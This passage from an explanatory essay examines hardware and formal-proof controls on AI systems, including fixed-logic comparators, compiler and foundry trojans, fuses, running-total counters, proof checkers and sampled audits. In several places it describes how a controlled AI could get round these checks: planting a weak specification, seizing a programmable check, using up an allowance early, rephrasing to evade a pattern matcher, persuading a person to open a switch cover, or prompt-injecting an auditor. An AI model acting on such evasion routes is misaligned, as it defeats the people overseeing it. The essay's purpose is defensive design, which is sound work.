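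An AI might also plant a weakness on purpose. The risk is greatest if the designer uses the same model that the verifier is meant to restrain. But ARIA, the British agency that commissioned the flexHEG reports, says in one of its funding calls that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI" (quoted in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, 2026). Checking a proof is mechanical, even when finding it was very hard. If a small, trusted program checks every step, it doesn't matter whether a person or an untrustworthy AI found the proof.

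*SLED-IFV* (2026) applies this to proofs about which signals in a chip can affect which others. A language model divides a large proof into smaller ones, and a conventional solver validates the result, so the model doesn't add to the trusted computing base.

This protection covers only the statement somebody chose to prove. An AI that drafts the comparator's specification could write 120 instead of 100, then supply a valid proof that the circuit blocks every command above 120. It could also leave the maintenance line off the list of what to protect. A person therefore has to write the specification, or at least read it carefully. That is easy when the specification is one sentence, but a larger verifier might need hundreds of pages.

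### Tools that change what they translate

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained in the 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* why reading a program's source code can't show that the program is safe. A compiler translates the source code people write into instructions for the processor. Thompson described a compiler that recognises the login program and adds a secret password while translating it. The password doesn't appear in the login program's source, but a careful reader would still find the code that adds it in the compiler's source.

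Thompson's compiler therefore also recognises its own source, and adds both tricks whenever it compiles a new version of itself. The attacker can then delete the tricks from the source, and compiling the clean source will still produce corrupted compilers. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

Synthesis tools turn design code into circuits, much as compilers turn source code into programs, so the argument about compilers also applies to verifiers. A corrupted tool could add a hidden counter that makes the comparator pass everything after a million commands. The counter would not appear in the design code, so any proof about that code would still hold.

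An engineer can draw a circuit of seven gates by hand, without the tool. For a larger circuit, the engineer can check the tool's output by running the same design through a second, unrelated tool and having a third program prove that the two results behave identically.

Checking the output also works for software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Because Claude examined the compiled code, anything harmful that a compiler had added would be included, but it could still get through if it violated none of the chosen properties. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the length of the proofs at a billion lines, which no person could read. Confidence in them depends on the program that checks them, which a compiler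 could also have altered. Proof checkers can be small, and unrelated teams can write their own, which reduces that risk.

### Changes made at the foundry

A foundry can alter a chip after the checks on its design are complete. Engineers call a hidden, harmful change a hardware trojan. Many trojans need extra gates, which an inspector might see under a microscope. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), by Becker, Regazzoni, Paar and Burleson, describes one that instead changes the dopants in a few transistors. Dopants are impurities that chip makers add to silicon to control how it conducts. Changing them can fix a gate's output permanently at 0 or 1 while leaving every gate and wire in its usual place.

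Becker and colleagues applied this to a design based on the random number generator in Intel's processors. The altered generator still passed standard randomness tests, but an attacker who knew about the change could predict its output by trying about four billion possibilities instead of 2¹²⁸.

In 2014 Sugawara and colleagues detected altered dopants with an electron microscope, so Cankaya slightly overstates the difficulty in calling such changes "nearly impossible to detect even with electron microscopy". Sugawara's team first had to strip away the chip's upper layers, which destroys the chip, so an inspector can check only a sample of chips this way.

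The pump comparator is much harder to tamper with undetected than a random number generator. Suppose the foundry altered the gate that combines the five lowest command bits so that it always output 0. The comparator would still block commands of 128 or more, but it would wrongly pass the 27 commands from 101 to 127. The engineer's test of all 256 inputs would find this immediately. Nobody can test a random number generator that way, because it has no list of correct outputs.

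A trojan that adds memory is more dangerous, because that test can miss it. Altered dopants can create a little memory, since a transistor that never conducts may leave a wire disconnected for certain inputs, and the wire then keeps its previous value for a while. Testing all 65,536 ordered pairs of commands would find the simplest cases. A foundry that added parts could hide a whole counter. Cutting the comparator's power every hour, with the motor disconnected, would reset most counters before they reached a large number. *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components* recommends combining analysis of the design with runtime measures that stop a trojan from being triggered.

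### Chips that stay untrusted after inspection

Cankaya's working paper from the research institute MIRI describes a system for checking AI agreements between rival states. Its list headed "Always untrusted, even if inspected" includes every information-processing chip that the relying party, the side depending on it, did not make and assemble in its own country. The list also includes software, unless the relying party wrote it or can formally verify it. It does not include the system's glass splitters and isolators.

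The rule comes from nuclear arms control. Inspectors may want to confirm that an object is a real warhead, while its owner wants to keep the design secret. One solution is an "information barrier", a device that measures the object's radiation and shows only a pass or fail light. The owner worries that the device will leak the measurements, and the inspectors worry that it will show "pass" for anything. According to Cankaya, researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A review quoted in the paper found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

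Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton built an information barrier for warhead inspections around the 6502, a processor from 1975 with about 3,500 transistors. Nobody in 1975 could have planned to sabotage an inspection decades later, and the chip is simple enough to examine closely. The 6502 runs instructions, so the case for trusting it rests on its age and simplicity.

The pump's owner can do something similar. The comparator's seven gates, four ORs and three ANDs, fit on two standard logic chips with four identical gates each. Many manufacturers sell such chips for well under a dollar. The owner could pick one of each at random from ordinary stock and connect them with visible wires. The manufacturers can't know which chips will guard a pump, and the limit of 100 would be set by the wiring, which anyone can check.

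No such shortcut exists for large chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists checking a scanned chip layout against its design code as an unsolved problem. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) finds that no single countermeasure gives enough protection, and recommends the strongest assurance for the most critical chips.

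### Parts from separate suppliers

Cankaya's proposal would still let states use foreign chips. In the proposed auditing centre, three small computing clusters with different hardware, software and supply chains process the same data. The operator trusts one, the inspector trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. A result leaves the centre only if all three clusters produce it, so a single corrupted cluster can block a result but can't forge one. An owner who puts two comparators in series could similarly buy them from unrelated makers.

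In *Verifiable ASICs* (2016), Wahby, Howald and colleagues objected that comparing chips from two foundries gives no assurance if the foundries collude. They counted only 13 top-end foundries, in five countries. A comparator can use much older technology, so its owner has far more suppliers to choose from. But suppliers can share a weakness without colluding, which is another form of common-cause failure. If two suppliers used the same AI model to design their chips, a flaw introduced by the model could appear in both designs.

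### A slow chip that checks a fast one

Some checks involve too much calculation for any chip the owner can trust. Wahby and colleagues give the example of India, whose own foundries were 25 years behind the state of the art and made chips about 100 million times worse, measured by chip area multiplied by energy use. They therefore proposed that a fast, untrusted chip do the calculation and prove to a slow, trusted chip that the result is correct.

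This can work because checking a result may take far less effort than computing it. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a simple example in the 1970s, and it happens to concern matrix multiplication, the main work of AI chips. Suppose the untrusted chip claims that C is the product of A and B, three matrices with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Repeating the calculation in the ordinary way would take a billion multiplications. Instead, the trusted chip waits until it has C, picks a column of 1,000 random numbers, r, and tests whether

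A(Br) = Cr

This takes only three million multiplications. If C is wrong, the two sides differ for almost every choice of r, and the untrusted chip had to deliver C without knowing r.

Zebra, the system that Wahby and colleagues built, extends this kind of check to any calculation arranged as layers of additions and multiplications. The trusted chip asks a random question about the last layer. The answer depends on values in the layer before, so the trusted chip asks about those next, and continues until its questions concern only the original inputs, which it already has. An untrusted chip that gave a false result must keep inventing answers to support it, and these will almost certainly end in a contradiction. The probability that a false result passes is below

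ε = (⌈log₂ |y|⌉ + 5d log₂ G) / |F|

where |y| is the number of outputs, d the number of layers, G the number of gates in each layer and |F| the number of different values the arithmetic uses. With 1,024 outputs, 20 layers of 1,024 gates and 2.3 × 10¹⁸ values, ε is 1,010 divided by 2.3 × 10¹⁸, or about one in 2 × 10¹⁵. This limit holds whatever strategy or computing power the untrusted chip has. It does assume that the chip can influence the trusted one only through their shared interface, which may require separate power supplies.

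In earlier systems, producing a proof took at least 100,000 times as much work as the calculation itself. Zebra beats running everything on the trusted chip only if the untrusted chip is more than a decade ahead and the calculation has tens of thousands of suitable operations. Even then, the gain in the examples was only two- to threefold.

The operator must also regularly receive a hard drive of precomputed data. *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (Wahby, Ji and colleagues, 2017) points out that the original cost calculations ignored this precomputation. Cost is still the main obstacle, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), which favours cryptographic proofs because they don't require trust in hardware.

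Cankaya suggests a simpler arrangement for checking a claimed result. A small trusted device sends the inputs, but not the claimed answer, to a fast untrusted chip. The chip repeats the calculation, and the trusted device compares the two answers. The chip can't fake a match because it doesn't have the claimed answer. The trusted device needs to be little more than a comparator.

None of this would help with the pump's speed limit, which a trusted chip can check directly with seven gates. Zebra also handles comparisons badly. The method would be more useful if the owner wanted a long numerical simulation of wear before approving a week of commands. The proof would show that the untrusted chip ran the agreed simulation, but not that the simulation predicts wear correctly.

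### Loading the circuit

Most FPGAs lose their configuration when the power goes off and reload it at startup from a separate memory chip on the board, so writing to that chip can change the configuration. Many FPGAs also accept a configuration through a test port, and some let a processor, or even part of the FPGA's own circuit, rewrite the configuration during use.

A designer can disconnect the test port, write-protect the memory chip and choose an FPGA that accepts only authenticated configurations, but the authentication circuitry may itself have a flaw. In *The Unpatchable Silicon* (2020), Ender, Moradi and Paar reported one in a widely used family of Xilinx FPGAs. It was in the fixed part of the chip, so no update could remove it.

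The alternatives to a loadable configuration differ in who can change the limit and how:

| Where the limit is | What the AI would need in order to change it | How the owner corrects a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| FPGA configuration | Access to the memory chip or a loading port | Loads a new configuration |
| Gates fixed by the foundry's masks | Somebody to replace the chip | Replaces the chip |
| One-time fuses | Control of the circuit that blows them | Blows more fuses, which works in only one direction |
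| Manual switches | Somebody to move them | Moves the switches |

A fuse on a chip is a tiny link that a strong current permanently breaks. Eight fuses could store the pump's limit as a binary number, and the designer should let an intact fuse mean 1 and a blown one mean 0. An AI that gained control of the fuse circuit could then only turn ones into zeros, which always lowers the limit, so it could stop the pump but never speed it up. With the opposite convention, the AI could raise the limit from 100 to 255.

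Eight toggle switches could store the same number, and no electrical signal can move them. They need a locked cover because a person can flip them in seconds, and an AI might still persuade somebody to open the cover. The switches must also connect directly to the comparator. If a processor reads the limit from them instead, software can ignore it.

### Errors that nobody can correct

If the comparator's limit is set to 100 but the true safe limit is 80, it passes 20 harmful speeds for as long as it stays in place. The measures that keep an AI from changing the limit also make it harder for the owner to correct it, which is why flexHEG's rules are updatable. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems with a mathematical proof that extends Gödel's logic to AI. A comparator this simple should need updates only to its limit, not to its logic.

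Blowing more fuses can lower the limit after it has been set. The number 100 is 64 + 32 + 4, and blowing more fuses can only remove terms from that sum. If the limit should be 80, the closest safe setting is 68, which rules out 12 safe speeds. A row of 100 fuses that each lowered the limit by one would allow exactly 80, but neither design could raise the limit to 120 if that turned out to be correct.

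Replacing the whole board allows any correction. The owner could have one person order the new board, another test all 256 commands, and a third fit it while the pump is off. This is practical for one pump, but an operator with 10,000 pumps might need months, and many would keep the unsafe limit in the meantime. Replacement also makes the board supplier part of the trusted computing base.

A better arrangement is to make permanent only the parts that are unlikely to need changes. In Cankaya's system, the devices that record network traffic have minimal, non-programmable logic, but the computers that judge the records can run new software, so inspectors can later re-examine old records with better programs. Making everything permanent would be a drawback for a general-purpose service. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), a design for protecting AI models from hostile states,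 lists fixed software as a constraint that limits general use.

On the pump, a fixed comparator could block speeds above 100, which would break the motor, and a programmable check in front of it could enforce a lower limit to reduce wear. The owner could set the lower limit to 80 today and revise it next year. An AI that took over the programmable check could run the pump at speeds from 81 to 100, but the fixed comparator would still block 101.

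## What a circuit without instructions can check

The pump's owner put the rule about wear into a programmable check because the rule might change. Other rules may belong there because they are too complicated to build from gates, although in principle a circuit with no program can enforce any rule about a fixed number of bits. The designer can list every possible input with its verdict and build the list into the chip as a lookup table.

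A table that lists a verdict for every n-bit input needs 2ⁿ entries. The pump's 8-bit command needs 256 entries, which fit in 32 bytes at one bit per verdict. A 40-bit input needs about 1.1 trillion entries, or 137 gigabytes, and someone has to decide each one. Sudhakar's *Hardware-Enforced Action-Space Determinism via Distilled Perception and Circuit-Level Arbitration* keeps its table small by sending every unlisted input to a default.

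Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in 1949 that almost every possible rule on n bits needs at least roughly 2ⁿ/n gates, which is about 27 billion for 40 bits. Many useful rules are exceptions because their structure lets a circuit check them with far fewer gates. For example, checking a 40-bit number against a fixed upper limit takes at most 39 gates, because each bit after the first adds no more than one.

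### Rules in order of difficulty

The common kinds of rule rank roughly as follows, from the easiest to build to the hardest:

| Rule | Example | What the circuit needs | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Speed of at most 100 | Less than one gate per bit | Harmful uses of permitted speeds |
| Allow-list | Payments to 1,000 known accounts | About 40,000 gates for 40-bit account numbers | A payment to the wrong account on the list |
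| Counter | At most 200,000 litres an hour | An adder and some registers | Harm that doesn't depend on the total |
| Finite pattern | No payment before a supplier check | A table of states | The same content in another form |
| Hash | Only files that people have reviewed | Tens of thousands of gates | Whatever the reviewers missed |
| Signature | Only jobs that an authority approved | Similar or larger circuitry, plus a key | Whatever the key's holder approves |
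| Formal proof | Only plans with a proof that they obey a limit | A proof checker with its own memory | Harm that the proved statement leaves out |

An allow-list compares the input with each permitted value. Recognising one 40-bit account number takes 39 gates, and combining the results for 1,000 accounts takes another 999.

A finite pattern is a rule about the order of events. A finite-state machine can enforce it by recording how far a sequence has progressed. In *Enforcing Benign Trajectories*, Dang (2026) builds such a machine for AI agents that call software tools. The system compiles records of verified harmless tool calls into a table of which call may follow which, with bounds on each parameter. For instance, an office agent might be allowed to pay a supplier only after looking the supplier up, and only up to $500. While the agent runs, a gateway looks up each call in the table,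 which takes the same time however large the table is. Fixed logic could do the same lookup as Dang's software gateway, but neither could determine whether the supplier's invoice was genuine.

A circuit with a fixed number of states can count only up to a fixed maximum, so it can't check that brackets match in text with unlimited nesting. This limit is usually acceptable, since an 8-bit counter handles 255 levels. A more practical problem is that a circuit looking for a prohibited phrase matches exact bytes, so an AI could get past it by expressing the same idea in other words.

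A circuit can check whether a file of any length is approved by computing its hash, or fingerprint, and comparing it with a stored list. This works for a set of approved programs, but not for an email the AI has just written, because nobody has reviewed it yet. With a signature, the circuit needs no list and only checks that the holder of a key approved the item. Forzani's kill switch does something similar with ChaCha20-Poly1305, a standard cipher that attaches a check value to each message. In all these cases, the circuit enforces a judgement that somebody else made.

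In a document posted on the repository Zenodo in 2026, Chenu Melchior of Al Ain University proposed a device that combines several of these rules. It would have a bounds checker, counters for resource use, a pattern matcher for communications, a kill switch and a "deadman's switch" that requires regular cryptographic signs of life. Under its ambitious specifications, the device would check each action within 5 nanoseconds, one clock cycle at 200 megahertz, and handle 16,384 agents and 10,000 prohibited patterns at once.

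The counters would need little memory. A 32-bit count and a 32-bit limit for each agent come to about 131 kilobytes. The patterns would need more. If each is 20 bytes long, a machine that looks for all of them at once may need about 200,000 states. A full table, with an entry for each combination of state and next byte, would have 51 million entries of 18 bits each, or 115 megabytes. Designers can compress such tables heavily, because most entries lead back to states near the start.

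Chenu Melchior claims that no software on the agent or its host can disable, delay or bypass the enforcement. As with BRIK64's device, whether this is true depends on who can update the rules, because an owner who blocks 10,000 patterns will want to revise them.

### A limit on the total

Suppose the pump moves one litre a second for each unit of speed. At speed 100 it moves 100 litres a second, and the comparator passes every command. After an hour the total is

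100 × 3,600 = 360,000 litres

If the tank can safely take only 200,000 litres an hour, the AI reaches the danger point after 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes, without sending a forbidden command. A comparator with no memory passes every command of 100, however many came before it. The owner could lower the speed limit to 55, which keeps the hourly total to 198,000 litres, but that would also block short, harmless bursts above 55.

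A running total solves this. The pump accepts one command per millisecond, and at speed 100 it moves 100 millilitres in that time, so the circuit can simply add up the commands. If T is the total so far in millilitres and x is the new command, the circuit should

pass if x ≤ 100 and T + x ≤ 200,000,000

and add x to T whenever a command passes. T needs 28 bits. The proof that it never exceeds the limit is short: it starts at zero, a passing command can't take it over 200 million, and a blocked command leaves it unchanged. An engineer could also test all 69 billion combinations of total and command in just over a minute, at a billion tests a second.

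But the AI's ordinary commands now change the circuit's stored state, and the designer has to decide when to clear it. If the circuit resets T on the hour, the AI could run the pump at full speed from half past one to half past two and move 180,000 litres on each side of the reset. That is 360,000 litres in 60 minutes, which the counter was supposed to prevent. The designer can fix this by limiting the sum of separate totals for the current minute and each of the previous 60, which take about 1,400 bits to store.

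A power cut could also clear the totals, so an AI that could interrupt the power might then pump another 200,000 litres straight away. The circuit should therefore start with its totals full and let them run down as the minutes pass. Whatever the designer does, the AI can still use up the hour's allowance in 33 minutes and leave the plant unable to pump for the other 27, which is a new kind of influence.

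### Turning an email into numbers

A pump command is already a number, but most of a language model's output isn't. Suppose an office wants a circuit to check its AI's outgoing emails. The circuit could easily check the recipient, the length and the number of attachments if something else extracted those fields first. Software normally does this extraction, because an email can contain other emails, text encoded in several ways, and attachments inside attachments.

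The software is then part of the trusted computing base and has the same weakness as the decoder for text commands to the pump. If it reports the wrong recipient, the circuit will approve the wrong email.

Cankaya thinks minimal hardware with fixed logic could compare bits, manage memory slots, read file headers and check whether a piece of code carries the right signatures. Cankaya leaves more demanding tasks, such as reassembling files from network packets and screening them, to faster and more complex machines.

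A designer can also avoid the translation by making the AI fill in a form. A payment reminder might take 40 bits: 16 for the customer's number, eight to pick one of 256 standard letters, and 16 for the amount. The circuit would check each field separately, so it wouldn't need the trillion-entry table, and pass the same 40 bits to a program that prints the letter. That program is still software, but its input is so small that engineers can examine the program thoroughly. The office could use this system to send reminders but not to answer a complaint.

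Translation is even harder for programs. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. The same is true of almost any question about what programs do, so neither a circuit nor a computer can correctly fill in a field such as "never deletes a file" for every program. But whoever writes a program might supply an argument that it never deletes a file, and checking an argument is usually easier than finding one.

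### Proofs that a small machine can check

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) bases a plan for controlling very capable AI on this idea. An AI would submit a program or a proposed action together with a formal proof that it meets a specification. Secure hardware would check the proof and allow the action only if it was valid. The plan would put these gates, called "provable contracts", in front of DNA synthesisers, drones and the GPUs that run AI. People would control the specification, with help from AI. The AI could write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker.

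The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, but checking one means going through it once. Tegmark and Omohundro cite Metamath, a system for writing mathematics in a form that computers can check. It has a 300-line Python verifier whose running time is proportional to the length of the proof. A more capable AI will find proofs faster, but it still can't prove something false, so this protection, like the comparator's, doesn't depend on the AI's capability.

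Checking some proofs takes very little hardware. For claims about yes-or-no variables, a proof can be a series of clauses, each saying that at least one of several things is true. A single rule, called resolution, produces new clauses from old ones:

from (A or B) and (not A or C), conclude (B or C)

Suppose an AI has to prove that the pump comparator blocks every command in which b7, the bit worth 128, is on. The wiring gives the clause (not b7 or block). The AI assumes the opposite of the claim, that b7 is on and "block" is off. Resolving the wiring clause with "b7" gives "block". Resolving that with "not block" gives the empty clause, which is a contradiction, so the claim must be true. With 40 variables, a clause fits in 80 bits and each step takes a few hundred gates. Storing 1,000 clauses takes 10 kilobytes.

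Engineers have already used such proofs for FPGAs. In "proof-carrying hardware", the supplier sends a proof with the circuit, and the customer checks the proof before accepting the circuit. *Proof-Carrying Hardware via IC3* (2014) extended the method to circuits with stored state, like the pump's running total, and reported that checking a proof was significantly faster than producing it. An owner could require such a proof before loading any new verifier.

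General mathematics needs a larger checker. The de Bruijn criterion is the principle that a small checker should guarantee everything a proof system accepts. According to *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (2019), the checker in HOL Light has only several hundred lines of code, although many other systems have no such small checker. Lean, a widely used language for machine-checked proofs, needs more code. The MadMode blog post *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* counts over 1,000 lines in the core of one independent Lean checker and over 5,000 with the modules it imports.

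Those line counts understate how much has to be trusted. A checker written in 300 lines of Python also relies on an interpreter, an operating system and a processor, which are all part of the trusted computing base. A dedicated circuit could replace all three, but it would need memory for the proof and for the theorems the proof uses.

Such a circuit would also come close to having an instruction set. A Metamath proof is a list of labels, and each label selects the rule or theorem that the checker applies next. In Dullien's sense, the proof is a program that the AI writes. This can still be safe because each step can only produce a statement that follows from earlier ones, and the checker accepts the proof only if it ends with the statement the owner asked for.

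Cankaya cites a research design called TrustGuard as a precedent. In it, a small "sentry" re-runs a processor's arithmetic and holds back the processor's output until the results match. The FPGA prototype took 3,543 lines of hardware description, which gives some idea of how much work a hardware checker might take to build. The sentry can establish that the processor ran a program correctly, but not whether the program should have been run.

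Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that proof is the only guaranteed way to control such systems. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, it can be violated, and a sufficiently powerful AI may well find out how. This is reasonable for a finite machine and an exactly stated property. In practice, though, people would know only that nobody had found a proof. A proof might exist but be too long to write down, and a violation, if there is one, might be just as hard to find.

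### Harms that nobody can specify

Critics doubt that anyone can express the harms that matter in the symbols a proof requires. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to show that the landing software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for only about 20% of the risk in a Mars mission.

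The DNA synthesiser is a harder case. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating it inside a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Hatfield-Dodds says the proposal requires "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dickson points out that misinformation may be harder still, because even a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

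But a synthesiser doesn't need to predict what a new virus would do. Omohundro suggests that it could make only sequences on an approved list, perhaps one that a biosafety board maintains. The machine would only have to check each sequence against the list, and the board would make the biological judgements. A commenter on Dickson's essay made the related complaint that the original proposals concerned narrow questions, such as whether a machine can make certain known pathogens.

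In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but not with the conclusion. Omohundro's main reply is that engineers can design new systems so that proofs are possible, instead of trying to verify whatever systems already exist. This is a good answer to Turing's theorem, which rules out a method that works for all programs but not one for programs written with a proof in mind. Omohundro also notes that engineering disciplines already have formal models and design rules. The stated goal in these replies is to protect infrastructure, with software that has no security holes and hardware that doesn't leak signals, not to prove that an AI will behave well.

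Another participant described a harm that this approach doesn't address, in which a program triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database through a series of ordinary requests. Proving that this will never happen is much harder than proving that the program never runs two motors in opposite directions, because the proof would have to cover every system the program might contact. The pump has the same problem on a smaller scale. A rule that its speed never exceeds 100 is easy to state, but whether the basement floods depends on the pipes, the drains and the weather.

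The critics have a strong case against relying on proofs to certify everything an AI does, but a much weaker one against proofs about which commands a particular machine will accept. A fixed circuit can offer no more than the second kind of proof.

### What AI provers change

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro divided the work into four steps: discovering an algorithm, specifying what the code must do, writing the code, and proving that it meets the specification. They thought the last two were the hard ones. In the 2024 discussion, Omohundro relayed a forecast that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026.

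AI has since passed that level. Lean's official timeline for May 2026 records that Google DeepMind announced autonomous AI proofs of nine Erdős problems, open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and AI has proved harder results since. Until recently, few people could write formal proofs, which was a good reason to keep a verifier tiny. That reason is now much weaker, and owners can reasonably ask for proofs about larger circuits and ordinary software.

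Proofs about chips are also becoming easier. *QiMeng-TheoremV* (November 2026) describes AI agents that prove in Lean that different descriptions of a large circuit are equivalent. The agents propose intermediate versions of the circuit, use simulation to filter out wrong ones, and split the proof into smaller steps from one version to the next. Older automatic tools, called model checkers, work well on local properties, but complex arithmetic has too many possible states for them, so they often check only a limited number of steps of the circuit's operation.

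Lean can't yet check every step from a specification to a chip. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* describes a five-week project in which no human reviewed any proof. Lean's core checked the mathematics and the step from specification to generated design. A SAT-based tool then checked that the code given to the chip-making software matched that design, and that the final gates matched the code. Lean couldn't make these checks because, as of August 2026, no public tool could translate general Verilog, a common hardware description language, into Lean. Compilers like the one in *QiMeng-TheoremV* may provide that translation.

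People still have to choose which statements to prove, and this work grows as proofs become easier to produce. An owner who could once get only one proof about a pump might now receive a thousand, each with a statement that somebody should read. It is also still hard to know whether the symbols match the world. An AI might help by suggesting missing conditions, such as a limit on the hourly total, but people would still have to decide whether the list of conditions was complete.

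### Recording everything and judging samples

In Cankaya's system for checking AI agreements between rival states, fixed logic only records evidence, without evaluating its meaning. Programmable machines evaluate some of that evidence later.

Network taps, the devices that hash the traffic, read its outer structure, such as addresses and packet boundaries, but never interpret its contents, so they can't distinguish a prompt from a file download. Cankaya prefers this because it gives an attacker very little to exploit. The data centre's operator supplies a manifest, a list that matches the hashes to particular files and jobs, and the system later tests whether that list is true.

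The judging happens in the auditing centre, which is air-gapped, meaning that its computers have no ordinary network connection:

1. The inspector picks some of the recorded hashes, partly at random, and sends them in over a one-way link.
2. The operator supplies the matching traffic. If it is missing or gives a different hash, the operator has failed the check.
3. The centre's three clusters reassemble the files and compare them with the manifest.
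4. Each cluster runs the AI job again to see whether it gives the same output.
5. Software screens the job, for instance to see whether the model was on an approved list.
6. If the clusters agree, a minimal result leaves the centre. Otherwise, an investigation begins.

These computers have to be programmable because some of the rules can't be defined exactly. Checking a model against an approved list is mechanical, but deciding whether its output belongs to a covert influence campaign takes judgement. Cankaya expects AI inspectors to do some of this screening. In one protocol Cankaya cites, the inspector may answer only true, false, unsure or error, so each answer reveals at most two bits. Because inspectors can re-examine old records, a cheater also has to fool programs written later. The flexHEG reports put a programmable guarantee processor beside every AI chip to make such judgements,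 whereas Cankaya leaves them to computers in a few guarded rooms.

Sampling makes this affordable. If a fraction p of all jobs breaks the rules, and inspectors check n jobs at random without missing any violations, the probability of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Inspectors need 300 checks for a 95% chance of finding cheating that occurs in 1% of jobs, and 3,000 checks if it occurs in 0.1% of jobs. These numbers are almost the same whatever the size of the data centre. But if only one job in a million is harmful, 3,000 checks have a 0.3% chance of finding a harmful job.

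Cankaya assumes the opponent is a government that wants to keep its cheating secret, so a good chance of discovery may deter it. But an AI that needed to succeed only once might not care who found out afterwards. Sampling also comes too late to prevent harm. A comparator blocks a command of 150 before it reaches the motor, while an auditor who reads the pump's records a week later finds the command after the motor has burned out.

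The office with the AI that sends emails could use both methods. A fixed circuit on the AI's only outgoing line could limit how much data leaves each hour and hash all of it. A programmable machine in a closed room could then read a random sample of the emails. The AI could reach that machine only through the emails, but it could write one designed to manipulate the machine. This is called prompt injection, and Cankaya lists resistance to it as an open research problem.
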